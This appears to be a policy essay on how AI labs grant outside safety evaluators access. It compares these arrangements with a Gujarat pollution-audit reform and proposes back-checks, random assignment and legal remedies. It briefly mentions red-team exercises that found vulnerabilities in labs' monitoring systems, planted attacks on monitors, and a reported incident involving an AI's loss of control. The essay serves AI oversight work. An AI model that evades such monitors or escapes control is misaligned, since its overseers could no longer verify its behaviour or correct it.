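In September 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks both matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

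The assessors' own documents support the critics. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR also wrote in October that assessors should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

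OpenAI mostly defends the agreements as a beginning. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

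Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. He welcomes them anyway, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. That seems fair. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet given anyone employee-like access, and the planned second round with Transluce in early 2027 will be a better indication of whether it intends to give it.

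### Paid in access

A factory in Gujarat paid its auditor, but an AI company can also reward an assessor with access, which a research group may want even more than money. An assessor that has seen unreleased models can publish work that nobody else can, attract better staff and raise more from donors. It loses these advantages if the company doesn't invite it back. Refusing the company's money, as Transluce has done, removes one reason to be lenient, but the wish to keep access can still be another.

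METR is in a strong position to displease a company. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could survive losing access to either. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that assessors don't lose their place for honest criticism. But this is only one case, and outsiders don't hear about the groups a company never invited.

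Letting a company choose its assessor can bias the verdict even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors rate the safety of a system, and their ratings differ from the correct one only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the company can predict which assessor will give the highest rating and hires that one, the rating will be about 0.085 too high on average. Choosing the assessor at random would remove this bias.

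The usual reply is that a company has little choice of reviewer anyway, because few organisations have the expertise. An Anthropic employee once argued online that no outside group could yet perform a full safety audit. Someone at METR answered that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than limits on METR's capacity or expertise. METR's later work supports that answer, because it put six people to work inside Anthropic once the company let them in. But the shortage of experts is still a problem for any scheme that draws reviewers' names at random, because if only one group is competent to judge a particular risk, everyone knows in advance which group will be chosen.

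*Social ties* are harder to regulate than contracts. The six METR employees at Anthropic have desks there, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Assessors need this kind of access to find things out, but it is also how people become friends. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The forensic experts who tilted their scores towards the side they thought had hired them had much less contact with that side than the METR employees have with Anthropic.

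The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same audit firms became far more truthful when their incentives changed. But their false reports were probably deliberate, and a bonus for accuracy can correct deliberate lying more easily than an assessor's sincere wish to think well of the people they work with. Rotating assessors would limit these attachments, but assessors would leave just as they began to understand the company. Gujarat's rule against auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row clearly wasn't enough by itself.

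The hardest bargaining is over *redactions*. Shortly before Anthropic announced its tiers, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but reviewers often need the same facts to assess a risk. For example, a description of how a model was trained might help a competitor copy it and also explain why it deceives people. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, researchers worried that control over publication and access would give the companies too much influence over the reviews.

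The right to dispute a redaction in public is a good partial solution. It makes hiding an embarrassing fact risky for the company, because readers will learn that an assessor objected. Frequent objections are less effective, since readers can't tell a serious omission from a trivial one. Transluce's arrangement helps here because a committee can read the complete report and judge whether the redactions were justified. Its weakness is that the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

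Critics also doubt that small teams can do the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

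But small teams are good at finding specific faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar result from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

Finding a fault is much easier than showing that there are none. Suppose a company has 40 areas that need checking, three of them have serious problems, and a team has time to examine ten areas chosen at random. The team has a 59% chance of finding at least one of the problems, but less than a 2% chance of finding all three. A board should therefore take any problem found in a short assessment seriously, and give much less weight to a finding that everything looks fine.

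### METR on the speed of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026, METR published its second review of what Anthropic says about automated research, covering the August risk report. This matters because an AI that does most of the work of building its successor could make progress much faster than outsiders can follow. Later that month, NPR, apparently referring to METR's work, cited a recent report about AI significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development as an example of how outside evaluators inform the public. The report had worried people in the field and added to calls for regulation.

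This makes the review a useful test of whether an assessor can alarm the public about the company that gives it access. Anthropic's agreement with METR passed that test in that the review came out three weeks after the agreement and people outside the company could react to it. Under the old Gujarat system, an auditor who reported severe pollution would probably have lost the client.

But Anthropic may welcome the news that AI is speeding up its research. The news could persuade investors and customers that the company is ahead, though it could also bring stricter regulation. For the same reasons, it could raise or lower the value of the shares held by the employee on the board's list. METR's earlier finding that Anthropic had argued its case badly is therefore better evidence of METR's independence, since it is hard to see how that finding could have helped the company.

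Research speed is also one of the few subjects where a second team could repeat an assessor's measurements. The team could draw 40 research tasks at random, let Anthropic's staff use AI on half of them, and compare how long each half took. This would take some of the company's time, and it would miss projects that nobody would attempt without AI. But it would be a much better check than another survey, given METR's doubts about whether people can answer such surveys accurately.

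### Applying Gujarat's rules to AI

Neither company's arrangement has all the features of the Gujarat reform, and most of the missing ones would take control away from the company.

| Change made in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | No, Anthropic chose METR | No, OpenAI chose all four and must approve Transluce's team |
| Flat fee from a central pool | No pool, but METR raises its own funds | No pool, but Transluce takes no payment |
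| Outsiders repeat 20% of readings | No announced equivalent | No announced equivalent, though METR and Apollo may look at some of the same training |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No announced equivalent | No announced equivalent |

The public can read much of what AI safety reviews produce, which is one advantage over the old Gujarat audits, where the report went to the factory and the regulator. If METR published a weak argument, other researchers could criticize it, but they couldn't check the non-public evidence behind it.

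Back-checks would be the easiest feature to add. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 checkable claims in a company's safety case, such as how many planted attacks a monitor caught, and three of them are false. If a second team repeats four of the 20 checks at random, it has about a 51% chance of catching at least one of the false claims. An assessor who takes part in several reviews would face the same risk each time. The second team would need the same access as the first, and the company shouldn't know beforehand which claims it will test.

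A pool could then pay accuracy bonuses, but only for claims of this kind. Paying assessors for agreeing with a second team about the chance of a catastrophe would reward both teams for sharing a bias, as reciprocal scoring can.

A central pool would be harder to set up politically than financially. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, it would receive $20 million a year, less than a third of what METR raised in six months. But the developers would have to agree to pay for assessors they couldn't dismiss. Someone would also have to run the pool, and if the developers appointed that person, they would regain much of the control they had given up.

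A law could settle who chooses the reviewer, but California's doesn't. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits. The act relies instead on disclosure, and the coin-jar experiments showed that disclosure doesn't necessarily make advice more honest.

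A law that only made audits compulsory might not achieve much more. Gujarat had required audits for 13 years before the experiment began, with auditor rotation and penalties for false reports, yet nearly a third of the readings in the unreformed system were still falsely reported as within the limit. A stronger law would stop developers from choosing their own assessors and pay for someone to repeat part of the assessors' work.

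In the meantime, courts may occasionally provide a check on outside assessors. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case makes internal records public, people will be able to compare them with what outside assessors reported. But lawsuits come after the harm and can't be relied on to happen.

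Even an accurate assessment needs someone to act on it. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. If METR or Transluce found a system too dangerous to run, neither could order the company to stop. The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's regulator in these agreements is the committee that will receive Transluce's complete findings. Its members sit on the board of OpenAI's foundation.
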